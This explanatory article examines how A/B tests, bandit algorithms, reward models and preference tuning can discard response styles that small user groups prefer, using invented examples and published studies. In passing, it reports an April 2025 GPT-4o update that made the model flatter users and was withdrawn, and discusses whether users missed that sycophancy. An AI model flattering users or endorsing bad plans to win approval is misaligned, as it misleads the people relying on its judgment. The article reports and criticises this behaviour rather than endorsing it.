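# How early pruning in AI selection pipelines can discard response styles that small groups value

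## How selection pipelines choose between response styles

AI developers choose among candidate responses, prompts and models by testing them and dropping the ones that do badly. A selection pipeline is a chain of such tests, from the first trial of a new prompt to the last round of training. Most of what it removes should be removed, such as wrong answers, broken formatting and replies that miss the question. But developers also use the same tests to choose between response styles that are equally correct, and a low score may then only mean that most raters prefer a different style. Early pruning means dropping an option before there is enough evidence from some group to judge its value to that group. The group may never discover that value, because nobody offers it the option again.

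### Response styles and who prefers them

A response style is a recurring way of answering that can vary while the content stays the same. It includes the answer's length, formality, warmth, dialect and format, such as paragraphs or a list. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of what personal assistants remember about their users' preferences, similarly distinguishes how an assistant communicates from the substance it produces. The two overlap a little in practice, because a shorter answer usually leaves something out. The same person also wants different styles at different times. In most of the studies behind that benchmark, the setting that worked better varied with the task, the circumstances or the user's prior knowledge. For example, readers new to a topic got more from plain-language summaries of research, while readers who knew the topic rated all versions about the same.

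A minority style is one that a small group of users prefers and most users do not. The group can be demographic, but it can also be people who read answers aloud to someone else or people who strongly dislike exclamation marks.

Much of the public evidence on such tastes comes from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI system should behave and then rated answers from 21 language models. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) took two contrasts, warm against impersonal and concise against thorough, from preferences that recur in that survey. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the free-text descriptions and found that truthfulness was the only trait more than a quarter of respondents asked for. About 15% mentioned a human-like manner. Of those, 57%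 wanted it and 33% rejected it, which is roughly 9% and 5% of all respondents. These figures probably understate how many people hold a view, because respondents wrote only a few sentences about what first came to mind, and the coding scheme left out detailed requests about brevity or language style.

A small share of users can still be a lot of people. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT, it acknowledged that some users preferred the model's style and warmth, and said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people. OpenAI instead offered style settings in its newer models, including one called Friendly. The 0.1% figure measures how many people kept choosing an old model, not how many liked how it wrote.

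### Where the selection happens

In the most familiar kind of selection, a developer shows different users different prompts or models and keeps whatever they rate highest. An A/B test does this with two versions and a fixed split of the traffic. A bandit algorithm tries the options and shifts trials towards those that do well. Researchers call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines, and an arm here can be a style, a prompt or a whole model. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and observes the reward for that arm only, so it has to try some arms that look worse to learn whether they are. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. He also notes that one arm may be great in some contexts and terrible in others, so when the algorithm can observe something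 about the visitor, the aim becomes a policy that matches arms to contexts. Without such information, the algorithm can only look for one good arm for everybody.

Researchers already apply bandit methods to language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists many papers on choosing prompts this way, and *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) treats entire models as the arms. These methods are attractive because they make good use of limited trials. In *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026), the task was to find the most useful of 100 prompts under a brevity constraint, with as few as three trials per prompt on average. One of the methods, successive rejection, discards weak prompts in rounds and uses the remaining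 trials on the survivors. With enough trials, the bandit methods recovered more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's usefulness, compared with 20% to 50% when trials were spread evenly. A procedure's elimination rule is the condition under which it stops trying an arm.

User tests can carry a lot of weight in a real launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had found the model slightly off, but good results in A/B tests persuaded the company to go ahead. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in Willison (2025), so general approval influenced both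 training and the launch decision. The episode shows how heavily a company may rely on average approval, though not that a small group lost a style it valued. OpenAI itself wrote of its 500 million weekly users, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference".

Ratings from real users are slow and expensive, so later stages usually replace the user with a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgments to give each response a score. The judgments mostly come as pairs: someone sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

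$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

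Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard version assumes all annotators share the same preferences. Suppose 100 people each compare a short answer with a long one, and 92 pick the short one. The fitted gap is ln(92/8), or about 2.4 points in favour of the short answer. The gap would be the same if all 100 people had identical but slightly inconsistent tastes and each picked the short answer with a probability of 92%. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether eight people want something different or nobody does.

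Developers also use reward scores to filter training data, keeping examples that score well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a stricter variant for comparison data, in which reward models check each recorded pick, keep it if they agree and reverse it if they disagree. In a check, human judgment supported 92% of the reversals, so most of the reversed picks were probably mistakes. But the rule does not distinguish a mistaken pick from a sincere pick by someone with unusual taste, and if such people are few, their picks will barely affect the overall agreement rate.

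When answering, a best-of-n system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n makes the selection stricter. Best-of-n doesn't change the underlying model, so a style that loses every time can still be recovered. Preference tuning changes the language model itself by training it on comparisons or reward scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

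### An invented example

A hypothetical assistant has four candidate styles, A to D. A majority group makes up 92% of its users, and a minority with different tastes makes up the other 8%. The table gives the chance that a user from each group is satisfied with an answer in each style. The last column gives the pooled mean, which is the average rating over all users, weighted by each group's number of ratings. For B, that is 0.92 × 0.55 + 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.574.

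| Style (invented numbers) | Majority, 92% of users | Minority, 8% of users | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.676 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.659 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.574 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.496 |

The developer can take two of the four styles forward and keeps A and C, which have the highest pooled means. A and C are nearly identical, so adding C gives nothing to a majority user who can already have A. For a minority user, adding C raises the best available score only from 0.40 to 0.42. Adding B instead, by far the minority's favourite, would have raised it to 0.85.

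Dropping a style that a minority values in an early round matters only if the product can offer two styles, for example through a setting, or if later rounds use a criterion other than the pooled mean. If the developer launches a single style for everyone and picks it by pooled mean, style A wins regardless of which style comes second, so the halving itself does not leave the minority worse off.

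### A wrong goal and thin evidence

Two quite different failures can remove a style like B.

One problem is that selecting for the highest pooled mean is the wrong goal. The pooled means in the invented table have no sampling error, and B is still third, so a developer with unlimited data would also drop it. More data makes B less likely to survive. Luck puts B ahead of C about one time in four with twenty ratings per style, but almost never with a thousand, so the developer can be very confident in dropping B.

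The other failure comes from having too little data. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant adopts one of several other possible goals, keeping the best style for each group. Applied to the true numbers, this goal keeps A and B. But the developer has only ratings. If twenty randomly chosen users rate each style, they include an average of 1.6 minority users, and about one time in five they include none. With fifty raters per style, the average rises to four, but even with exactly four, B satisfies two or fewer of them 11% of the time, which is enough to make it look ordinary. With the three to ten trials per option that appear in prompt selection, a group of this size would contribute less than one rating per option on average. More data does help here, especially from the minority, and confidence intervals can help determine how much is enough.

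Collecting more ratings helps when a pipeline has too little evidence, but not when its selection rule has the wrong goal. A developer can tell these problems apart by checking whether the rule would still drop the style given accurate data on how much every group values it. If it would, collecting more ratings is a waste of money. A pipeline can easily have both problems, so a developer who corrects the goal without changing how many people in the minority are asked may see no improvement.

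Pooled goals are often criticized. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that averaging and majority voting suppress minority tastes, and that the losses add up for a person who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. Pooling can also fail when no group is a minority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three rater groups of equal size, one preferring answers of 20 to 35 words, one 60 to 90 words, and one technical answers of 40 to 60 words, and no answer length suits all three. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the target should be average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal one or some robust compromise, a choice that a larger sample will not settle.

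It is harder to say how often real users differ as sharply as the invented ones, because there is little data on individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The personal rankings correlated with the overall ranking at only 0.43 using Elo ratings, which update after each vote, and at 0.04 using a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all of a user's votes. Both figures come from the same votes, and some users had cast as few as 25. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, so someone with 25 votes can't have judged most of the pairs. Some of the apparent disagreement must therefore be noise, but the study can't show how much.

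In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants and found stable differences in how much response length mattered to them. But participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to estimate individual preferences well. Adding personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while building a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points.

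In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to the individual's own earlier ratings did only marginally better than one tuned on everyone's. This may be evidence against the worry that pruning discards styles small groups value, since tastes may overlap more than critics of averaging suppose. But a handful of conversations per person may also be too little to tune on. The original ratings also came from models instructed to stay under 50 words, so participants had little chance to show a preference for long answers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not test what happens when people who share an unusual taste pool their ratings.

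### Studies that follow a style from stage to stage

Few studies follow one response style through a whole pipeline. The argument that pipelines lose minority styles therefore relies on separate studies of user tests, reward models, best-of-n and tuning, which used different models and different people. The links between the stages are partly inferred.

The closest exception concerns dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and followed ten families of open models through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference tuning and reinforcement learning. At each step, they measured how far the replies took on the user's variety. They also found dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in one preference dataset used for training. Their study does not include user tests or best-of-n, and it does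 not establish whether speakers of these varieties want replies written in them. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) examines different steps, from splitting text into tokens through pre-training and reward models to the final answers. Yang found disadvantages for dialect at every step, but mostly in how well models handle dialect that users write rather than in dialect as a style of reply.

Two other studies track overall variety. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared four successive versions of one model and found that the stylistic range of its fiction shrank during training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that how much variety was lost at each stage depended on the training data. In two lines of one model family, supervised fine-tuning removed the most on average, 62% of the base model's variety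 of meaning in one line and 38% in the other, while preference tuning removed a further 4% and 23%. Overall variety is an imperfect measure of whether one style survives, because a model can keep much of its variety and still lose the style that some group of users wanted.

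## Deciding what the selection should preserve

Even with perfect data on how much each group values each style, a developer has to decide what the selection is for. In the invented example, selecting by the pooled mean favors style A. A developer who wants the worst-off group to be as satisfied as possible would choose B, because the less satisfied group gets 0.55 under B and only 0.40 under A. If the product can carry two styles, the developer can also look for the pair that does best when each user gets whichever of the two suits them better.

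| Styles kept (invented numbers) | Majority, 92% of users | Minority, 8% of users | All users | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.676 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.574 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.678 | 0.43 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.712 | 0 |

Coverage loss is the most that any group loses by getting its best option among those kept instead of its best option overall. If only A is kept, the minority gets 0.40 instead of 0.85, so the coverage loss is 0.45.

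Switching everyone from A to B would lower satisfaction by 0.15 for the 92% of users in the majority and raise it by 0.45 for the minority. Out of a thousand answers, the majority would be satisfied with 138 fewer and the minority with 36 more. Keeping both styles gives the minority the same gain without the majority's loss, but it raises overall satisfaction by only 0.036 compared with A alone because the minority is so small.

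A developer who cares only about the average should still prefer A and B to A and C, provided each user can get whichever style in the pair suits them better. Ranking the styles by pooled mean and keeping the top two gives the wrong pair, because the ranking scores each style as if every user had to use it.

### Arguments for each goal

The pooled mean counts every user equally, and if only one style can ship, it selects the one that satisfies the most people. It also partly reflects how strongly people feel. Each minority user gains three times as much from B as each majority user loses, so B would overtake A if the minority made up more than a quarter of users. At 8%, B can't overtake A however strongly the minority prefers it, because each minority user would have to gain more than 1.7 on a scale that ends at 1.

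*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical argument for averaging. Comparisons show how much better a group likes one response than another, but not how satisfied the group is in absolute terms. Suppose we treat the satisfaction rates in the invented example as scores and add 0.5 to all of the minority's. The minority would make the same choices as before, but the majority would now be the worse-off group under every style, so the worst-group goal would select A instead of B. The average would rise by the same amount for every style, so the ranking of styles by average score would not change. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores (plus a constant) gives an answer that doesn't depend on such arbitrary shifts. They favour equal weight per user because any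 other weighting would need a strong justification.

This is a good argument against the worst-group goal when all the data are comparisons. It is weaker when the developer also asks people whether an answer satisfied them, although two groups may mean different things by "satisfied". Coverage loss avoids the problem because it uses only differences within a group. For example, adding 0.5 to all the minority's scores leaves its shortfall under A at 0.45. The proof does not rule out coverage loss either, since it applies only to rules that score each response independently of the alternatives.

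The worst-group goal makes most sense when only one style can ship and a bad fit would make the answers unusable for some people. If the minority listens to answers through a screen reader and can't follow style A, it may be acceptable to mildly annoy everyone else. The goal also doesn't require knowing how large each group is, which helps if the raters don't resemble the users. But it would give a group of one user in ten thousand the same weight as a group of 8%. It can also let a group that is hard to please determine the choice for everyone. If a third invented group liked every style about equally little, with satisfaction between 0.30 and 0.32, that difference of 0.02 would decide which style ships. Minimizing coverage loss would largely ignore this group, because its satisfaction is nearly the same with every style.

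The menu can serve both groups without loss, but the figure of 0.712 assumes that every user gets the right style. Suppose the system guesses each user's taste and is wrong equally often for both groups. With a wrong guess, a majority user loses 0.15 and a minority user loses 0.45. Because there are so many majority users, the menu does worse than A alone once the error rate passes about 21%. A setting that leaves A as the default is safer, since only people who want B will switch, but many of them may never find it. If a quarter of the minority finds it, the overall gain falls from 0.036 to 0.009.

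Developers also have to maintain each additional style. If the style is a paragraph of instructions in the prompt, they mainly need to test it again whenever the model changes. If it needs its own tuned model, they also pay for training, storage and serving, and have fewer ratings for improving each version. Sometimes one policy for everyone is better. Shirali and colleagues mention systems that can't tell who is using them, and questions where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

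For most products where a style needs only an instruction, a default with a visible alternative seems the best of these choices. It gives up little of what selecting by the pooled mean would preserve. The decision is harder when the alternative requires a separate model.

### When comparisons hide the average

A developer can adopt the pooled goal and still miss it, because most preference data are comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short. For a given population, the distortion is

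$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method's choice}}$$

and a method's overall distortion is the worst value across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that users could on average have been twice as well off.

Utility here runs from 0 to 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the score gap between two responses is β times the difference in their utility. β describes how reliably people pick the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, but if the difference is only 0.1, they pick the one they value more 62% of the time. A preference ten times as strong therefore produces far fewer than ten times as many votes beyond an even split.

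The proof uses this by pairing a small group that has strong preferences with a large group that has weak ones. As an invented example, suppose 20% of users value a special style at 1 and every ordinary style at 0, while the other 80% value each ordinary style at 0.1 and the special one at 0. When β is 5, the special style wins 0.20 × 0.993 + 0.80 × 0.378, or about 50%, of its comparisons with any ordinary style. This looks like a tie, even though the special style is worth 0.20 on average and each ordinary style only 0.08. If there are many ordinary styles and each user gives one comparison, no method can tell which style is the special one, however many users take part.

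Because of such cases, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle notice that the same people keep choosing the special style. The limit still applies to a wide range of standard voting rules, which won't favour an option that loses narrowly to every other.

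Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit exactly. It searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. When β is large, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad, even with no limit on how far the tuned model can move from the original. When the model must stay close to the original, as in normal practice, their distortion can grow exponentially with β. These bounds come from populations constructed to be difficult, so an ordinary pipeline may do much better.

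Shirali and colleagues have a less extreme example, in which three equally large groups rate short, medium and long summaries. All three groups give medium summaries 1 point. One group gives long summaries 4 points and short ones 0, another does the reverse, and the third gives both 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average, at 1 point against 1.33 for each of the others. But they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks them first, even though no group strongly wants them. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this ranking.

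In the four-style example, even a method with no distortion would drop style B. If we treat the satisfaction rates as utilities and set β to 5, A wins about 63% of comparisons with B, so the comparisons favor A, as the average does.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the guarantee to groups. Its method learns a single policy that can give different responses to members of different groups. Every group that the developer names in advance has the same distortion limit that NLHF achieves for the whole population, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, because the developer can run NLHF on each one separately. But a user may be both over 60 and a beginner, and can still receive only one answer. With ten groups, treating every combination as its own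 group could mean more than a thousand separate problems, each with very little data.

When almost all members of a group share a favourite response, and the model can move far enough from its starting point to give it, the limit improves towards 1. In the invented example, the minority would then get nearly all the value of B. But smaller groups require more data. To make the error for an 8% group as low as the error for the whole population, the developer needs roughly 12.5 times as many comparisons in total. The system also needs data on who belongs to which group, both in training and when it answers.

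Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They looked at everyone together and at groups defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the group that fared worst, the method's average distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for picking the coffees in equal proportions without any learning. The methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than this equal mix did. The experiment shows, using real tastes, that improving the average can hurt particular groups. However, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt.

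### Five rankings of language models

Such a guarantee protects only the groups that a developer has thought to name. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, instead started from votes and looked for a few rankings that together account for most of them. Their data came from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and included 89,193 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and separate rankings for votes grouped by language, language family and type of task, which gave them 389 candidate rankings.

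A ranking predicts how likely each model is to win a given vote. In this study, a ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen minimum probability, apparently 65% for the headline figures. One global ranking covered 21% of votes. A set of five rankings covered more than 96%, counting a vote as covered if at least one of the five covered it.

The coverage figure alone does not support Moondra and colleagues' conclusion that almost everybody belongs to one of five camps. If every voter flipped a coin and five rankings each made a confident random guess about every vote, at least one would be right 1 − 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 97%. The global ranking lacks this advantage because it gets only one guess and is often unsure. The study also measured coverage on the same votes it had used to fit the rankings.

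Arena's data do not identify voters, so the study treats each vote as a separate "user". Someone who voted fifty times therefore counts as fifty users, and that person's votes may fall under different rankings. As a result, the study can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's changing or careless choices.

There is better evidence that language matters. Grouping votes by language produced much wider gaps between models than grouping them at random or by the hour. Small samples may explain some of this, since they exaggerate gaps and the study included groups with as few as 50 votes. In the group for creative writing in Italian, the fitted ranking puts four models in order even though voters had compared them only as two separate pairs. Differences between languages may also reflect how well a model writes each language rather than which response styles voters prefer.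 Thai speakers, for example, will vote against a model that writes poor Thai.

The result about choosing models may be more useful to a developer. The top five models in the global ranking include three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, much like the near-identical styles A and C that the invented developer kept. Under a stricter threshold of 80%, the top six models together covered 21% of votes, while six models chosen to complement each other covered 39% or 61%, depending on the algorithm used to choose them. Each voter saw only two models, so these percentages rely heavily on estimates of how that voter would have judged the rest. But a developer whose product offers several models can easily check whether the shortlist consists of closely related ones.

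A convincing test of the five camps would need several votes from each person. The developer could use half of each person's votes to assign people to groups, then check whether each group's ranking predicts its members' remaining votes better than the global ranking does.

### Groups defined by preference and groups defined by identity

Demographic categories are an easy alternative because developers can often ask for them or guess them, but they may not predict which style a person wants. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want an assistant to write in the language variety their group uses. The participants were 498 Black Americans who use African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use Queer slang.

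Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as how many passes the players made. One assistant offered suggestions in standard American English for one video, and a second used the participant's own variety for the other. A standard suggestion might begin "Of course, I think it's", and the African American English version "Fa sho, I feel like it's". The suggestions stopped before giving an answer, so participants had only the wording to help them decide whether to accept one or work out the answer themselves. The order of the assistants and videos varied. Afterward, participants said which assistant they preferred and why. The main analysis included the 399 and 406 people who had recognized the language variety as intended.

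About 70% of the African American English speakers preferred the standard English assistant. They also trusted it more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (72% of the time versus 68%). The Queer slang speakers were split about evenly between the two assistants. They felt the slang assistant was more of a social presence, but they also found it more frustrating.

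A developer who gave every African American English speaker the dialect version would therefore give most of them the version they liked less. Offering only standard English would overlook the other 30%, some of whom said the dialect assistant felt relatable or sounded like them. Queer participants disagreed as sharply about Queer slang. One wrote "I enjoy being called diva!", while others thought the assistant was mocking them.

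The percentages don't measure how strongly people felt. An even split can come from two committed camps, from people who hardly care, or from a mixture, and a single choice per person can't show which. The comments suggest at least some strong feeling on both sides. Participants were also judging particular imitations. GPT-4 wrote the suggestions, and the researchers kept those that at least four of five raters, not necessarily speakers themselves, recognized as the intended variety. Several participants called the suggestions unnatural or disrespectful. Someone who rejected these phrases might accept better ones, or might object to any machine using the dialect.

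Preferences can also depend on the medium. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked university students who regularly use African American English to rate chatbot conversations. In text, the students rated the standard English version highest on every user-experience quality and rated heavy dialect particularly low. In speech, they preferred an African American voice, especially with standard English wording. Only 12 students rated the text and 8 the speech, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is still a reason not to assume that a preference in one medium holds in another.

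Identity is still useful for deciding whom to recruit, because a developer who never asks speakers of a dialect can't learn what they want. But the groups used in the selection should be based on what people choose, preferably over several occasions. A style setting is practical for this because the people who turn it on form a group by preference, and the system can identify them from the setting when it answers.

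### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how difficult these judgments are. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. OpenAI said some subscribers needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It made no change at the time to the API, which other developers use to access its models.

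OpenAI did not say whether that 0.1% was a share of all users, paying users or those active on a given day. The difference matters because people on the free plan could not select GPT-4o after August 2025. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose the model was higher. For example, if one user in twenty had access (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

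For the same reason, nobody outside the company can reliably convert the percentage into a number of people, and published estimates differ widely. Fortune's figure of about 100,000 implies a base of 100 million users, while 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025 would be 500,000. A daily figure also leaves out people who used the model once or twice a week, and everyone who had stopped using ChatGPT after the first removal.

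Under the pooled goal, the retirement is easy to defend. Even 500,000 people would hardly affect the average, and keeping an old model running takes money and staff time. Under the menu goal, the decision depends on how much those people lost when they had to use the best remaining option. If the Friendly setting and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm in newer models can preserve the style, they would be much cheaper than maintaining a whole model, but the usage figure doesn't show whether they can. A better test would have been to have the remaining GPT-4o users compare its answers with those of a newer model set to Friendly, without telling them which was which.

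Critics also argued that people missed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If so, the case for keeping it is much weaker. Telling someone that a bad plan is good changes the content of the answer and not only its style, and a developer can refuse to offer such answers however many people enjoy them. Under all the goals compared above, satisfaction counts whatever causes it, so the developer has to rule out unacceptable answers before applying any of them.

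A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, so a charge of sycophancy does not settle whether the warmth was worth keeping. A developer could test this by writing a warm and a neutral reply that point out the same flaw in a business plan. If users prefer the warm reply even though it disagrees with them, they value the style itself, and it belongs among the candidates for the menu of styles. If they like the warmth only when the reply praises the plan, their high ratings were for the praise.

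## How much evidence to require before dropping a style

A developer who has chosen a goal still has to decide when the ratings are good enough to act on. One common elimination rule drops an option only when the data clearly show that another is better. Another rule drops options on a fixed schedule, even if the data don't yet show a clear difference.

### Waiting for separation or cutting on schedule

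Successive elimination requires strong evidence before dropping an option. As Slivkins describes it, the algorithm tries every remaining option in each phase and updates a confidence interval around each option's average, which is a range that very probably contains the true mean. It then drops any option whose interval lies entirely below another's. As a result, it drops clearly bad options early but can keep close rivals for a very long time.

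The width of the interval can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any ratings between 0 and 1. With n ratings, the true mean lies within a distance r of the observed average with at least 95% probability, where

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 0.30 on either side of the average for 20 ratings, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000.

Successive halving starts from a fixed budget instead. In the version in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), the algorithm divides the budget equally between rounds, spreads each round's share evenly over the surviving options, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. With the four invented styles and 160 ratings, there are two rounds of 80, so each style gets 20 ratings before the first cut. If each style's average matches its true mean, A's interval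 at that point runs from 0.37 to 0.98 and B's from 0.27 to 0.88. These intervals mostly overlap, but the algorithm still drops two of the four styles.

Halving appeals to developers because they know in advance how much evaluation it will require. It also works well for its usual purpose, finding good settings for training a machine-learning model. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), it has outperformed more sophisticated methods that always run a full evaluation. The survey also warns that halving may discard the eventual winner too soon if the early ranking doesn't resemble the final one. In tuning, the early ranking comes from short training runs, whereas a developer testing styles gets it from whoever happened to rate first.

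### When the pool decides before the group

The invented example shows how long the patient rule actually waits. To keep the arithmetic simple, set every observed mean to its true value and leave out the corrections that are needed when a developer checks the results repeatedly. Two styles with n ratings each then separate when the gap between them exceeds 2r, which happens at

$$n \approx \frac{7.38}{\text{gap}^2}$$

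| Minority's share of users (invented numbers) | Pooled gap between A and B | Ratings per style when the pool drops B | Minority ratings per style by then | Minority ratings per style needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.102 | 710 | 57 | 37 |
| 2% | 0.138 | 388 | 8 | 37 |

The last column is calculated from the minority's own gap of 0.45 in favour of B. With an 8% minority, the developer has those 37 ratings once each style has about 460 in total, well before the pooled rule drops B. The records already contain the evidence that B suits these users, so the problem is the pooled goal, and more ratings would not help. A developer who later breaks the results down by group could still find that evidence.

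With a 2% minority, the records contain about eight ratings per style from the group. The group's intervals then run from 0 to 0.88 for A and from 0.37 to 1 for B, which overlap too much to show which style it prefers. A smaller group has fewer members among the raters. It also raises B's average less, so the pooled gap is wider and the test ends sooner, leaving even fewer ratings from the group.

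The general condition follows from the same formula. The pool needs 7.38/(pooled gap)² ratings per style, of which the group supplies a fraction equal to its share of users. The group needs 7.38/(group gap)² of its own. The pool therefore decides first when

$$\text{group's share} < \left(\frac{\text{pooled gap}}{\text{group gap}}\right)^2$$

Here the pooled gap is 0.15 minus 0.60 times the minority's share, and solving for the share gives a threshold of exactly one sixteenth, or about 6%. Only minorities above that threshold show a clear preference before the pooled result eliminates their style. A weaker preference raises the threshold, to about 18% if the minority prefers B to A by only 0.20.

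The constant 7.38 cancels out of this condition, so requiring stronger evidence does not protect a small group if the same standard applies to the pool and the group. Slivkins uses a much wider radius that covers all options and all rounds at once, because checking the averages after every rating creates many opportunities for a false separation by chance. For a test of 100,000 ratings, his radius would raise the 710 ratings per style to about 8,850 and the 37 by the same factor, so the threshold would still be about 6%. An ordinary significance test requires less evidence and would separate A from B after about 170 ratings each, with a threshold of roughly 5%.

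### Early users and unlucky starts

These calculations assume that the raters are a fair sample of users from the first day, which may not be true. Musabirov, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*, ran an adaptive experiment on homework prompts in a programming course with more than 1,000 students. They point out that students who do their homework early may behave differently from those who do it later, so the algorithm can shift towards what the early students prefer. Their partial remedy is a burn-in period, during which the algorithm assigns options at random with equal chances. This precaution is sensible, but its effect wasn't measured, and it won't help much if the burn-in ends before the later students arrive.

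In the invented example, suppose the minority makes up 8% of all users but only 2% of those who try the assistant in its first week. A test that finishes within that week would drop B after eight ratings from the minority, as in the second row of the table. To avoid this, the developer would have to run the test for longer or recruit raters who match the eventual users.

Early evidence also has a more lasting problem, because the algorithm collects no more data on an option it has dropped. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially novel options and those with variable results. A learner who gets lucky results from an ordinary option tries it again and finds out that it is ordinary, but after unlucky results the learner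 stops trying the option and so doesn't correct the mistake.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that using earlier results to choose what to try next pulls the observed averages down under two conditions. A better record must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and an option that isn't chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. In the paper's smallest example, an algorithm tries two options once each and gives the third trial to the leader, or to the first option if they tie. With the pooled means of A and B, A's average is 0.06 too low and B's is 0.04 too low. Even the better option looks worse than it is, so the bias does not always count against the weaker one. The harm to a minority style comes from the individual runs in which it starts badly and is never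 tried again.

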